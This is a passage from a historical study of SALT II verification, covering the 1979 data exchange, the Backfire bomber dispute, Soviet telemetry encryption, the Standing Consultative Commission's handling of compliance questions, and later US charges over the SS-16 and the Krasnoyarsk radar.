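Warnke told Pincus that between 1972 and 1978 the Soviets had conceded every American demand on exchanging strategic data and counting launchers. He did not explain why, but part of the reason was probably the kind of agreement the two governments were now making. Unlike the 1972 freeze on silos, a treaty with equal ceilings and reductions is hard to carry out without an agreed starting number. If one side thinks the Soviet Union has 2,504 weapons and the other thinks it has 2,450, they will disagree about whether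 it has finished removing the surplus.

The 1972 argument over submarines had also shown that a limit based on an American estimate could cause a dispute if Soviet officials interpreted the estimate differently. By the late 1970s, Soviet secrecy was concealing less. At the hearing published in edited form on 1 May 1978, Warnke had put Soviet forces at about 2,500 launchers and bombers. The agreed table, dated six months later, gave 2,504.

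Histories of SALT often mark the change with a remark by Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation. In the usual version, he told the Americans they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history, then added that perhaps this was not a bad thing. The story seems to go back to *Endgame*, a 1979 history of SALT II by the journalist Strobe Talbott, who relied heavily on conversations with American officials. It is therefore an American recollection reported by a journalist, much like the Ogarkov anecdote from SALT I.

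Semenov cannot have made the remark at the signing, because he had left the delegation in 1978 and his successor, Viktor Karpov, exchanged the declarations in Vienna. If Semenov said it, he was talking about an earlier stage, when the Soviet side first agreed to supply figures or first produced some. The remark would have been natural for him, since the Soviet military had kept such figures from Soviet diplomats.

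### What the table added and left out

American analysts could have come close to the numbers in the table without Soviet help. In 1972 they counted 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers, finished or under construction, and estimated that the Soviet Union could retire 209 old ones in exchange for submarine launchers. That would leave 1,409, which is within one percent of the 1,398 that the Soviet Union declared.

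As in SALT I, such close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Moscow could have signed an American figure that was too low and kept quiet about the rest.

The table's first use was as a fixed baseline for measuring later changes. Both governments agreed which weapons belonged in each category and how many there were on a given date. The treaty required them to keep the table current in the Standing Consultative Commission and to report dismantling and replacement at least twice a year, but these duties never took effect because the treaty never entered into force.

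The declarations also gave each side a statement from the other that evidence could contradict. Suppose an American satellite had photographed an extra field of ten finished silos that had clearly been there since 1977. Without a declaration, the Soviet Union could have said that the Americans had miscounted. After June 1979, it would have had to explain why it had declared only 1,398 ICBM launchers. The Soviet figures for all ICBM launchers and for fixed ones were equal, which meant that the Soviet Union was also declaring no mobile ICBM launchers. A single deployed mobile launcher would therefore have shown the declaration to be false. A hundred mobile missiles in a warehouse, such as those the former CIA analyst David Sullivan alleged, would not have contradicted it, because the table counted launchers rather than missiles.

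Warnke had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an American statement about Soviet conduct, like those of 1972 on heavy and mobile missiles, was "of no value", but that a country could be held to a commitment about its own conduct. The June 1979 declarations met this standard because each government spoke for itself and signed.

The table gave no locations, so nobody could check the Soviet total base by base, or tell which silos were in dispute if the two sides' counts differed by two. It did not divide the launchers by type of missile. An SS-18 with ten warheads and an old SS-11 each counted as one launcher, and so did a bomber that Vance said could carry twenty cruise missiles. The table also omitted stored missiles, warheads, throw-weight, Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, and American aircraft based in Europe.

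The treaty also exempted some launchers by name. The United States still had 177 old, partly dismantled Atlas and Titan I launchers that a Soviet satellite could have photographed. Photographs alone would have misled an observer, but the parties agreed in writing not to count these launchers.

### The Backfire

The largest omission among aircraft was the Tupolev-22M, or Backfire, bomber. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, which Croker wrote as an American air force colonel in 1979–80, follows the argument over whether it was a heavy bomber. Western observers saw a prototype on the ground at Kazan in July 1970. It weighed more than twice as much as the American FB-111 and nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1.

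Whether the Backfire bomber was intercontinental depended on how its crew used it, so a photograph could not settle the question. Croker gives it a combat radius, the distance it could fly to a target and still get home, of more than 2,500 nautical miles without refuelling. The two countries' mainlands are 5,500 kilometres apart, or about 2,970 nautical miles, so on those figures a Backfire could not be counted on to bomb the United States and return. But early American estimates gave it a total range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough to reach the country on a one-way flight, and refuelling in the air could make a return flight possible.

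The American government was also divided over whether to count the Soviet Backfire as a heavy bomber. In 1973 Paul Nitze tried to raise the Backfire in the talks, and Kissinger had the delegation drop it. After President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the ceiling of 2,400 at Vladivostok in November 1974, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count toward it. Senator Jackson's office objected, and Kissinger then let the delegation include it among the heavy bombers. The American draft of March 1975 counted the Backfire, which the Soviet draft of February had left out.

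U. Alexis Johnson, the head of the American delegation, asked for intelligence to support the claim. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed, and Johnson concluded that the case was weak. American officials had weakened it further by keeping refuelling out of the discussion, because their own bombers depended on tankers and they did not want the Soviets to raise the subject. Johnson also thought the demand could not succeed, because counting the Backfire under the 2,400 ceiling would have forced Moscow to give up an additional missile launcher or bomber for each one.

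The visible-difference rule did not help with the Backfire either. The rule could separate a tanker from a bomber of the same type, but the Backfire was a bomber, and the dispute was about how far it would fly. Its probe for refueling in the air was visible, but a ground crew could remove the probe and later put it back.

In the end, Brezhnev handed Carter a written Soviet statement in Vienna on 16 June 1979, two days before the signing. It described the Tupolev-22M as a medium-range bomber and said the Soviet Union would not increase its radius of action enough for it to strike the United States. The Soviet Union also did not intend to give the plane that ability by other means, including refuelling in flight, and would not raise the rate of production. The statement gave no figure for that rate, but Brezhnev confirmed that it would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States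 was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

Some of the promises were easier to check than others. The Americans could use satellites to watch the aircraft leave the factory and arrive at bases, so they had some chance of noticing if production rose well above 30 a year. They could also see refuelling practice if they happened to be looking. A gradual increase in range through better engines or larger internal tanks would have been much harder to establish, especially since American agencies could not agree on the aircraft's original range.

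Even if Moscow kept every promise, it could have built about 195 more Backfires outside the ceilings, at 30 a year, between the signing and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985. That is more than the 156 heavy bombers it declared, and equal to about three quarters of the 254 weapons it would have had to remove. Opponents often used the Backfire to argue against the treaty. Croker thought it would be very hard for the United States to reopen the question once it had conceded that the plane was not a heavy bomber, and he expected any future limits to come from talks about nuclear forces in Europe.

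## The dispute over coded missile-test signals

SALT II limited some things that photographs of a closed silo could not show, including a missile's weight and the number of warheads it could release. American analysts learned about these largely from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began encoding some of its telemetry. The two governments then had to settle whether a country that had promised not to conceal its weapons could still encode its test signals.

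### What the signals carried

Engineers rarely get a missile back in one piece after a test flight, so they fit it with instruments that measure things like engine pressure, fuel flow and acceleration and transmit the readings as it flies. Robinson (1979) reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an *Aviation Week* article, that an ICBM test used about 50 channels of telemetry. An unnamed American official told him that without the fuel-flow readings, the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight would be hard to work out.

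Fuel flow matters because it lets an analyst weigh a missile from a distance. An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of propellant it burns each second multiplied by the speed of its exhaust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration it produces gives the missile's mass:

mass = (fuel flow × exhaust speed) ÷ acceleration

Suppose a missile burns 700 kilograms of propellant a second, its exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres a second, and an onboard instrument measures an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared at lift-off. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the missile's weight, 105 tonnes. The same calculation just before the last stage shuts down gives the combined weight of the nearly empty stage and everything it carries. An analyst who can estimate the stage's weight can subtract it to get the throw-weight.

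A radar can measure a missile's acceleration by tracking it, but acceleration alone does not reveal its mass, because a missile twice as heavy with engines twice as powerful would follow much the same path.

The *SALT II Text* limited each country to one new type of ICBM. It counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of an existing type, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant. An estimate of fuel flow that was wrong by 5 percent would make the calculated weight wrong by 5 percent, which was as much as a missile's weight could differ from that of an existing type before the missile counted as new.

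| SALT II limit | What photographs could show | What telemetry could add |
|---|---|---|
| One new type of ICBM | Length and diameter, if the missile was in the open | Launch-weight and throw-weight |
| No ICBM heavier than the SS-18 | Rough size | Launch-weight and throw-weight |
| Warheads per missile: 4 on the SS-17, 6 on the SS-19, 10 on the SS-18 | Nothing | Each manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead |
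| No lighter warheads on a MIRVed ICBM than those already tested on it | Nothing | The change in acceleration after each release |

The treaty counted release manoeuvres even when no warhead came off. This partly addressed Senator Glenn's concern that a missile might be able to carry 50 warheads but release only a few in tests. Radar might record ten objects leaving an SS-18, while readings from its dispenser could show that it had made the manoeuvres for releasing fifteen.

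Photographs could not fill the gap, because they showed only the outside of an object. Interpreters could measure a missile on its transporter and tell from marks around a silo that a launch had taken place, but they could not see how fast the missile had burned its fuel. The American radar in the Aleutians tracked the end of the test flights, which ran from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula. It could count the objects that came down, but it was poorly placed to observe the engines at the start.

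The United States relied on listening stations in northern Iran to pick up signals from early in a missile's flight. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a station receives nothing until the missile climbs above its horizon. The Iranian stations were about 1,000 kilometres from the launch site at Tyuratam. At that distance, a missile comes into view when it is about 80 kilometres up, ignoring mountains and the slight bending of radio waves. From eastern Turkey, about twice as far away, it would not come into view until it was more than 300 kilometres up, when most of its powered flight is over.

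### From the first complaint to Geneva

According to Robinson, the United States first objected to the coded transmissions under SALT I, in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet Union stopped coding until the tests of the later 1970s. The United States argued that neither side could conceal its weapons more rigorously than it had when it signed in 1972. This reading was contestable because the 1972 ban on concealment did not cover throw-weight or warheads.

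Carter's advisers wanted something firmer in SALT II. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* lists telemetry encryption on the agenda, under the topic of deliberate concealment. General George Brown, who retired in June 1978, attended for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so officials were discussing the problem before the test that made it urgent.

In that test, on 29 July 1978, the Soviet Union flew an SS-18 and sent much of its telemetry in code. In October, Secretary of State Vance went to Moscow to propose a written understanding on which test data the parties could encode. The Soviets rejected the proposal, according to American officials cited in Beecher's *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (1978). Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, then pressed for a total ban on coding. He warned the White House that without one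 he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979), some of his colleagues thought he had exaggerated the importance of the data and set back the chances of a treaty.

Soviet negotiators had maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. Foreign Minister Gromyko began to move away from this position when he met Vance in Geneva in December 1978. On 21 December, as Vance understood him, Gromyko said the two sides could agree on a principle that banned withholding telemetry when this impeded verification. The next day he insisted that the Soviet draft, which relied on the word "provided", placed a real obligation on his government, and he added that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes. But Vance (1978) told Washington in *Telegram From Secretary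 of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko still had not expressly acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification.

On 23 December Vance tried to apply the general wording to a particular case. In a session mostly without interpreters, he told Gromyko that what the Soviets had done on 29 July would impede verification even under their own wording. Gromyko did not contradict him and said he would recommend the modified text to the Politburo. This account comes from Vance (1978), *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, and the State Department's historians found no other record of the meeting. Talks on other subjects had gone badly that morning. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

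On 21 December, the day Gromyko accepted the principle, the Soviet military fired another SS-18 and again coded the signals. Moscow may have been showing how it intended to interpret the new wording. It is at least as likely that the General Staff was following its test schedule and had not told the Foreign Ministry about the test.

In January the Carter administration told Moscow that coding like that used in the December test would violate the new provision of the treaty. Moscow had not answered by the end of the month, The New York Times reported. The United States had similarly given its own interpretation of an agreement in 1972, with its unilateral statement on heavy missiles.

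The telemetry rule that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 is a common understanding attached to Article XV, which covers verification. Each party may transmit telemetry however it likes, "including its encryption", but may not deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Another understanding applies the ban on concealment to testing in general and forbids hiding which missile goes with which launcher. None of this text lists the measurements that a party must leave readable. Carter told Congress that month that the treaty barred the encoding of "crucial" test information, but he and Brezhnev had not agreed which information was crucial.

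### The loss of the stations in Iran

The United States lost its stations in Iran in the revolution of early 1979, while the two governments were still negotiating the final text. The administration planned to fly U-2 aircraft with new antennas along the Soviet border as a stopgap. American officials gave Robinson several reasons to doubt that this would work. The aircraft's antennas were much less sensitive than those on the ground, and the crews would need to know about a test well in advance. The plan also depended on bases in Pakistan, and Washington had just cut off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment.

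Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a group campaigning against the treaty that the Iranian stations had kept watch around the clock. Their warnings sent aircraft up from Alaska to observe the end of a missile's flight. He said the Caucasus mountains would make stations in Turkey virtually useless as a replacement, and that satellites could not do the job before the treaty expired. Graham wanted the Senate to reject SALT II, so he took the most pessimistic view available, but the geometry supports his claim about Turkey.

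SALT II gave the United States no remedy for this loss. The Soviet Union had not interfered with the stations, and it had no duty to help the Americans find other listening sites.

In Savranskaya and Welch's transcript of the Musgrove conference, Ambassador Dobrynin recalled that before the Vienna summit the Americans had asked for Soviet permission to make reconnaissance flights along the Soviet–Turkish border. "I don't know why you needed it," he told them, but Moscow was definitely against it. The request very probably concerned the U-2 flights that were meant to replace the Iranian stations. If so, Dobrynin, who had handled much of SALT II, had still not made that connection fifteen years later.

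Dobrynin told the conference that the Soviets grew impatient because American officials kept asking for concessions on the ground that the Senate would otherwise reject the treaty. This happened so often that the Soviet leadership held a special discussion of it in the autumn of 1978. "We got a little bit suspicious really," he said. General Starodubov also thought that the administration had raised many issues to protect itself from critics at home. According to Dobrynin, Brezhnev took little personal interest in verification. Soviet officers complained that the Americans were always asking another question.

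Vance answered that the political problem had been real. Opponents could say that the administration had not proved it could catch cheating, and the loss in Iran, which he remembered as the loss of a radar, came at the same time. Both recollections fit the documents from 1978. Turner did threaten to testify about the difficulty of verification, and Soviet officials could not easily tell his warning from a bargaining tactic.

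### Rowny's objection

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the American delegation, thought the December compromise was worthless. In an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called it a "Catch 22". The Americans had asked the Soviets not to encrypt any data. The Soviets replied that they would not encrypt data covered by the agreement's provisions, but then refused to include provisions covering the data the Americans wanted. Rowny counted this among several concessions that persuaded him he could not support the treaty.

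His argument works best for missile accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and which Soviet negotiators cited as an example of data they could lawfully code. Rowny went too far when he said the Soviets would not include any provisions. The signed treaty has detailed limits on launch-weight, throw-weight, the number and weight of warheads, and release manoeuvres, some of which an analyst could hardly check without telemetry. The Soviet Union would have had trouble arguing that coded fuel-flow readings had nothing to do with the treaty.

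The main argument for the compromise is that nothing better was available. In October the Soviets had refused a proposal milder than a total ban, and nothing in the record suggests that they would have accepted a total ban if the Americans had held out. Without a clause, they could have coded every channel and kept saying that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. The clause at least made that position hard to maintain, because it names encryption as one way a party might impede verification. It also gave the United States grounds for a complaint, and Gromyko had agreed on where to take it.

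Even when the Americans had grounds for a complaint, it carried less weight because the Soviets could dispute every step. The Soviets could say that a coded channel carried nothing relevant, or that the Americans could get the same information in another way. The American official who spoke to Robinson said that the Soviets used a new code each time, which made the signals all but impossible to decipher, so American analysts could not be sure what they were missing. They could compare a coded test with earlier uncoded tests of the same missile, but they had no earlier tests to use if the Soviets had coded a new missile's signals from its first flight.

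### What a complaint gives away

American secrecy created a further difficulty. To show that a coded channel impeded verification, the United States would have had to explain which measurement it lacked and why it needed it. If it complained about fuel flow on one channel, Soviet engineers would learn that American stations had been receiving that channel, that analysts had worked out what it measured, and that no other American instrument supplied that measurement. They would then know which measurement to hide if they wanted to cheat.

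The United States could also reveal information by not objecting. If it never protested the coding of some channel, Soviet officers might conclude that it did not need the data or had another source. Robinson's official revealed something similar when he said that the United States had a secret method for determining a missile's accuracy without telemetry. Another American told Robinson that the Soviets had been developing a way to record test data on board and recover it by parachute ever since they discovered how much the United States depended on intercepting telemetry.

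American officials avoided part of the problem by objecting to whole tests. In December 1978 Vance cited the coding used on 29 July, and in January the administration cited the test of 21 December. These objections revealed little except that the United States had noticed the coding, which the Soviets must have assumed, but they left the standard vague. A Soviet officer who wanted to comply could not have told from these examples which of the 50 or so channels he had to leave uncoded, and one who did not want to comply could claim the same uncertainty. The written understanding that Vance had offered in October would have set a clearer standard, but it would also have disclosed some of what the Americans needed. Washington was apparently willing to accept that disclosure when it made the offer, which the Soviets turned down.

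### The finding of January 1984

Soviet coding increased after the signing. On 23 January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements, including the encryption of missile telemetry. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, the main concern was a new ICBM, the SS-X-25, for which the Soviets had coded more than 90 percent of the test data. The Soviet Union had already tested one new type of ICBM since 1979, so if the SS-X-25 was a second, it broke the limit of one.

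The Soviet government rejected the charges, and at the end of January it answered with a list of alleged American violations. It said the SS-X-25 was not a new missile but a modernised version of the SS-13, an older ICBM. Under the 5 percent rule, that claim depended partly on the launch-weight and throw-weight of the two missiles. Telemetry was the best evidence on both, and the Soviets had coded nearly all of it. This made it harder for the United States to prove that the missile was new and for Moscow to convince anyone otherwise. Neither country had ratified SALT II, so the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a political commitment.

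The Heritage Foundation argued that coding telemetry and jamming satellites both interfered with national technical means, but SALT II treated them differently. Jamming disrupts the other side's receiver, which the non-interference clause forbids when the receiver is being used lawfully to verify compliance. Coding changes only what the missile transmits, so a country can code its signals without violating that clause, even if the other side cannot read them. Preventing this requires a separate commitment about the signals, and the one in SALT II applied only when the coding impeded verification.

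A satellite can photograph a silo whether or not the silo's owner agrees, but the owner of a missile chooses whether to transmit telemetry and in what form. The START treaty of 1991 limited that choice by requiring each country, with a few exceptions, to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests uncoded and to give the other side the recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

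## What satellites caught and how disputes were handled

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where the two governments had agreed to take disputes over coded telemetry, first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973. Much of what outsiders know about its work comes from a closed hearing on 25 September 1979, at which the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, testified. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) prints the transcript, with deletions, along with a July 1979 State Department report on the questions each side had raised.

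### Questions without a judge

The SCC consisted of two delegations, each with a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as its government wanted. The commissioners took turns in the chair, met at least twice a year and could exchange messages between sessions. Either commissioner could call a special session.

Under the ABM Treaty, the parties were to use the commission to "consider" questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They were to provide information "on a voluntary basis". The commission could not rule that a party had broken an agreement, order a remedy or demand documents. A side that was not satisfied with an answer could ask again, raise the question at a higher level or leave the agreement.

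Before the United States raised a question in Geneva, the intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, an interagency group studied whether it affected the terms of an agreement, and the president decided whether to raise it. Buchheim gave the senators three reasons for not raising a question: it might expose an intelligence source, it might be trivial, or the answer might take more intelligence effort than it was worth.

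The SCC's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim said the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public. Senator Edmund Muskie argued that the privacy had a drawback, because officials told the public that the commission had settled every question but nobody answered the specific accusations in the press, which people were more inclined to believe. Senator John Glenn suspected that an administration that had worked so hard to sell SALT II would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an unanswered question would fester and eventually undermine the agreement.

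The SCC spent only a small part of its time on compliance. Most of its work concerned procedures, such as how to dismantle an old silo so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The delegations first discussed compliance questions at a special session that the United States requested in early 1975. By 1979, according to Graybeal's list, the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets five. Buchheim thought the Soviets deliberately kept their number of complaints close to the American number. Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint legitimate, the one about American shelters over missile silos.

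### Silos that held no missiles

In 1973, a year after the freeze on new ICBM launchers, the United States found new silos under construction at several Soviet missile bases. The Heritage Foundation put the number at about 150. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the first article of the Interim Agreement and would add about 9 percent to the Soviet ICBM force. They differed in design from known launchers, but they were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown off and suspension equipment like that in a missile silo.

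The Soviets answered that these silos were hardened launch-control posts, from which crews would fire the missiles in other silos. The two sides discussed the silos through 1975 and 1976 while American agencies collected more intelligence. In early 1977 the United States concluded that the Soviet explanation was true and closed the question.

The satellites had found the silos during construction, but the photographs did not show what they were for. The Soviet answer gave the Americans a specific claim to test against later evidence. The Heritage Foundation, which usually distrusted Moscow, also found it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles where satellites were bound to detect them. It worried instead that the Soviets could, with little warning, convert the new silos to hold missiles.

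In another case the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. The Soviet Union had to retire an old launcher for each submarine launcher above 740, and SCC procedures of 1974 gave it four months to finish the work after a new submarine began sea trials. By early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 old ICBM launchers. The Americans had noticed and were about to complain when the Soviet delegation admitted the delay. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions, though the columnist Jack Anderson claimed American intelligence had found the work unfinished until October. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. He thought it broke the SCC's procedures but not the limits, because he did not believe the Soviets had more working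 launchers than the limits allowed.

The reports each side gave the SCC on replaced launchers could also be informative. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report being 6 submarine launchers over the 740 mark. They reported 23, which obliged them to retire more old launchers, and American analysts checked the figure and found it correct. Soviet negotiators had not offered this kind of correction in SALT I, and it was believable because it went against Soviet interests.

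### Shelters over American silos

The United States had put temporary shelters over its Minuteman silos since 1962 to protect construction work from the weather. The early ones covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for further modernisation and silo hardening. Four to twelve of these stood at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks.

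Moscow challenged the shelters as deliberate concealment, and Washington replied that they were only for protection from the weather. That may well have been true, but the shelters also hid the construction work. The Interim Agreement limited how much a silo could grow, so Soviet analysts had good reason to want to see that work. The shelters' size also weakened the American case. The 1972 text excused cover that was part of "current" construction practice, and the new shelters were nearly four times the size of the largest ones in use in 1972.

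In early 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded it, and the Americans said they had done enough. In November 1978 the Soviets raised the matter again in the SALT II talks, arguing that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the MIRVed Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

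Meanwhile, the Americans made a similar complaint. In early 1977 they saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range and objected that it could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviets said the Interim Agreement did not apply to the work there, but they later removed the net.

In both cases the missing evidence was a view of the silo. An explanation could not replace it, because a country that was secretly enlarging a silo would also say the cover was for the weather. Soviet officials had other ways to learn about American silos but would not openly rely on them. When the senators discussed how Moscow could check that old American launchers were out of use, Graybeal suggested a Soviet official could read county property records or walk up to the silos. Buchheim answered that the Soviets would never admit that a treaty provided for verification "by means of looking at Time magazine".

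### Two readings of the same record

In February 1978 the Carter administration sent the Senate a report on these questions, which the State Department published as *SALT one, compliance* (1978). It went through the American complaints one by one and treated each as resolved or still under discussion. Buchheim gave the senators the same view in 1979. He wrote that in every case the Soviets had stopped the activity or later information had removed the concern, and that none of it had affected the strategic balance.

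In June 1978 the Heritage Foundation published a critique of the report, arguing that the Soviet Union used every loophole and that the American government asked questions too late and was too easily satisfied with the answers.

The dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, shows how the two readings differed. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence radars against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When they raised the matter, the Soviets denied any such testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for safety or measurement at a test range. The American delegation had itself stated this exemption in April 1972. The radar activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised the matter. The State Department argued that this ended what could at most have been the first step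 in a long programme. The Heritage Foundation replied that the Soviets had run more than a dozen tests before the Americans complained, enough to collect the data they wanted.

The two accounts also disagreed about the source of infrared radiation that reached the heat sensors on some American satellites in 1975. The radiation was very strong and came from the western Soviet Union, and analysts suspected that the Soviets were trying to blind the satellites with lasers. The State Department concluded that it came from large fires along broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation doubted this, citing a report in *Aviation Week* that the energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire. If the source was a laser, the Soviet Union had broken the non-interference clause, but the published evidence does not settle whether it was.

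The two sides agreed about what had happened in most of the other cases. Both accepted that the Soviets had missed the dismantling deadline, and that the SS-19 was much larger than the missile it replaced but broke no agreed term. Graybeal and the Heritage Foundation also agreed that American unilateral statements did not bind Moscow. The Senate Intelligence Committee combined the two readings in its findings on SALT II. It expected the Soviets to exploit any ambiguity as far as they could, but called the SCC a valuable place to resolve disputes.

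The Heritage Foundation and Graybeal disagreed more sharply about how to write the next agreement. Heritage wanted precise definitions of critical terms, because vague ones had let the Soviets do as they liked. Graybeal wanted clear definitions of the weapons but thought that too much detail about forbidden conduct could backfire. If the treaty had listed exactly what counted as testing a radar against missiles, Soviet engineers could have designed tests that stayed just outside the list. The 1972 record supports Heritage on heavy missiles, since a numerical definition would have barred the SS-19 if Moscow had accepted one. It gives Graybeal some support on the SA-5, because the Americans could complain under a broad rule and the activity stopped.

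### The Reagan administration's findings

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981 with a view close to the critics'. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*, a folder of White House papers, shows that the administration soon postponed an SCC session from 25 March to 27 May. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted time to review Soviet compliance and decide whether the United States should keep observing the 1972 agreements. In a memorandum of 17 February, Carnes Lord of the National Security Council staff argued that quick action on compliance would satisfy important groups at home and show Moscow that the administration was serious. He also saw "potentially great propaganda benefits". These political motives are a reason to look closely at the evidence for each later finding, though they do not make the findings wrong.

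According to Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, the administration gave the SCC a much smaller role between 1981 and 1985, and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. The United States now responded mainly through a series of reports to Congress. The report of 23 December 1985 listed nine violations. In *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, Gertz (1986) reported in the *Washington Times* that a secret version listed a tenth, concerning the throw-weight of a submarine missile. His sources said the administration left it out of the public report because sensitive equipment had detected it.

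One of the charges relied on a number that Moscow had supplied. The secret report put the Soviet force at 2,522 to 2,544, above the limit of 2,504. Gertz calls these warheads, but 2,504 is the total of launchers and bombers that the Soviet Union declared when it signed SALT II. Because the treaty never took effect, Moscow did not have to reduce that total, and both governments seem to have treated it as a ceiling. A Soviet negotiator had written in August 1985 that his country had never exceeded it, so the two governments disagreed about the current count but not about the declared total.

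### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

The SS-16 was a Soviet ICBM designed to be carried on a vehicle. The SS-20, a shorter-range missile aimed mainly at Europe and Asia, used the SS-16's first two stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States feared that deployments of the two missiles would be very hard to tell apart, so SALT II banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16.

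The Soviets had tested the SS-16 missile at Plesetsk, a range in northern Russia, and American officials suspected that some were still there and ready for use. At the September 1979 hearing, Senator Glenn asked whether the Soviets had deployed any. Raymond McCrory of the CIA answered, but the government deleted his reply from the published transcript. Glenn then cited an *Aviation Week* claim that parts of the intelligence community put the number deployed at 40. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the Soviets had probably violated the ban, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous.

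The secret December 1985 report added that the Soviets "probably are removing SS-16 missiles and equipment from Plesetsk". According to Gertz, the report treated this as evidence that the Soviets had deployed the missile. But a test range would also have had equipment left over from the 1970s tests, and removing it would have looked much the same. Gertz mentions no photograph of an SS-16 launcher at an operational site, which would have contradicted the Soviet Union's 1979 declaration that it had no mobile ICBM launchers.

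A mobile missile is hard to photograph because its crew can keep it in a garage and bring it out between satellite passes. The United States had the same trouble with the SS-25, a newer mobile missile at the same test site. Soviet officials told American negotiators in 1984 that their forces had strict orders not to hide missiles or launchers. But according to the secret report, by the end of 1985 American intelligence had often seen what was apparently an SS-25 launcher under camouflage, and had never seen the launcher and its missile canister uncovered at the test site. Another Soviet assurance about either missile would not have helped much, because the Americans needed to see inside the garages and no agreement then required the Soviets to open them.

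### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Such radars take years to build, so the rule gave the other side a long warning, and satellites could check both a radar's location and its direction. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia, so it met neither condition.

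The Soviets said that the radar was for tracking satellites, a purpose the treaty exempted from its limits on large radars. The argument then shifted from the radar's position, which was visible in the photographs, to its purpose. The United States had given a partly similar answer in 1975, when Moscow questioned a new American radar on Shemya Island in the Aleutians and was told it was for verification, space tracking and early warning. Shemya is on the edge of American territory, so the treaty allowed an early-warning radar there. The Soviet defense of the Krasnoyarsk radar depended entirely on its being for space tracking, but the building closely resembled early-warning radars the Soviet Union was building elsewhere.

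Reagan's report of January 1984 called the radar almost certainly a violation, and a year later he dropped the qualification. The secret report of December 1985, as quoted by Gertz, said that continued construction and "the absence of credible alternative explanations" had strengthened the American view. The Soviets had taken no corrective action. In September 1987 they let a group of American congressmen walk through the unfinished buildings, but they still did not admit a violation. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted it in October 1989, in a speech to the Soviet legislature. He said it had taken the country's leaders some time to learn the whole truth about the station. By then his government had agreed to dismantle it.

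The admission came about six years after the discovery, although the photographs had shown the radar's location and direction from the start. During those years the United States had no easy way to force a correction. The SCC could not order one, and leaving the ABM Treaty would have freed the Soviet Union to build the nationwide defence that the radar seemed to foreshadow. The radar was also unfinished, so it was not an immediate danger.

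Reagan also acted on the other charges more slowly and less directly than his language suggested. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviets had violated their commitment to SALT II, yet in June 1985 he announced that the United States would keep observing the treaty's limits. Even when he abandoned them in May 1986, he said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, which the Krasnoyarsk radar violated.

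In 1988 the United States said that it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such a treaty by then, so the warning gave the United States some leverage. It would probably have given much less in 1983, when relations were at their worst in two decades. The Soviet Union walked out of the strategic arms talks at the end of that year.

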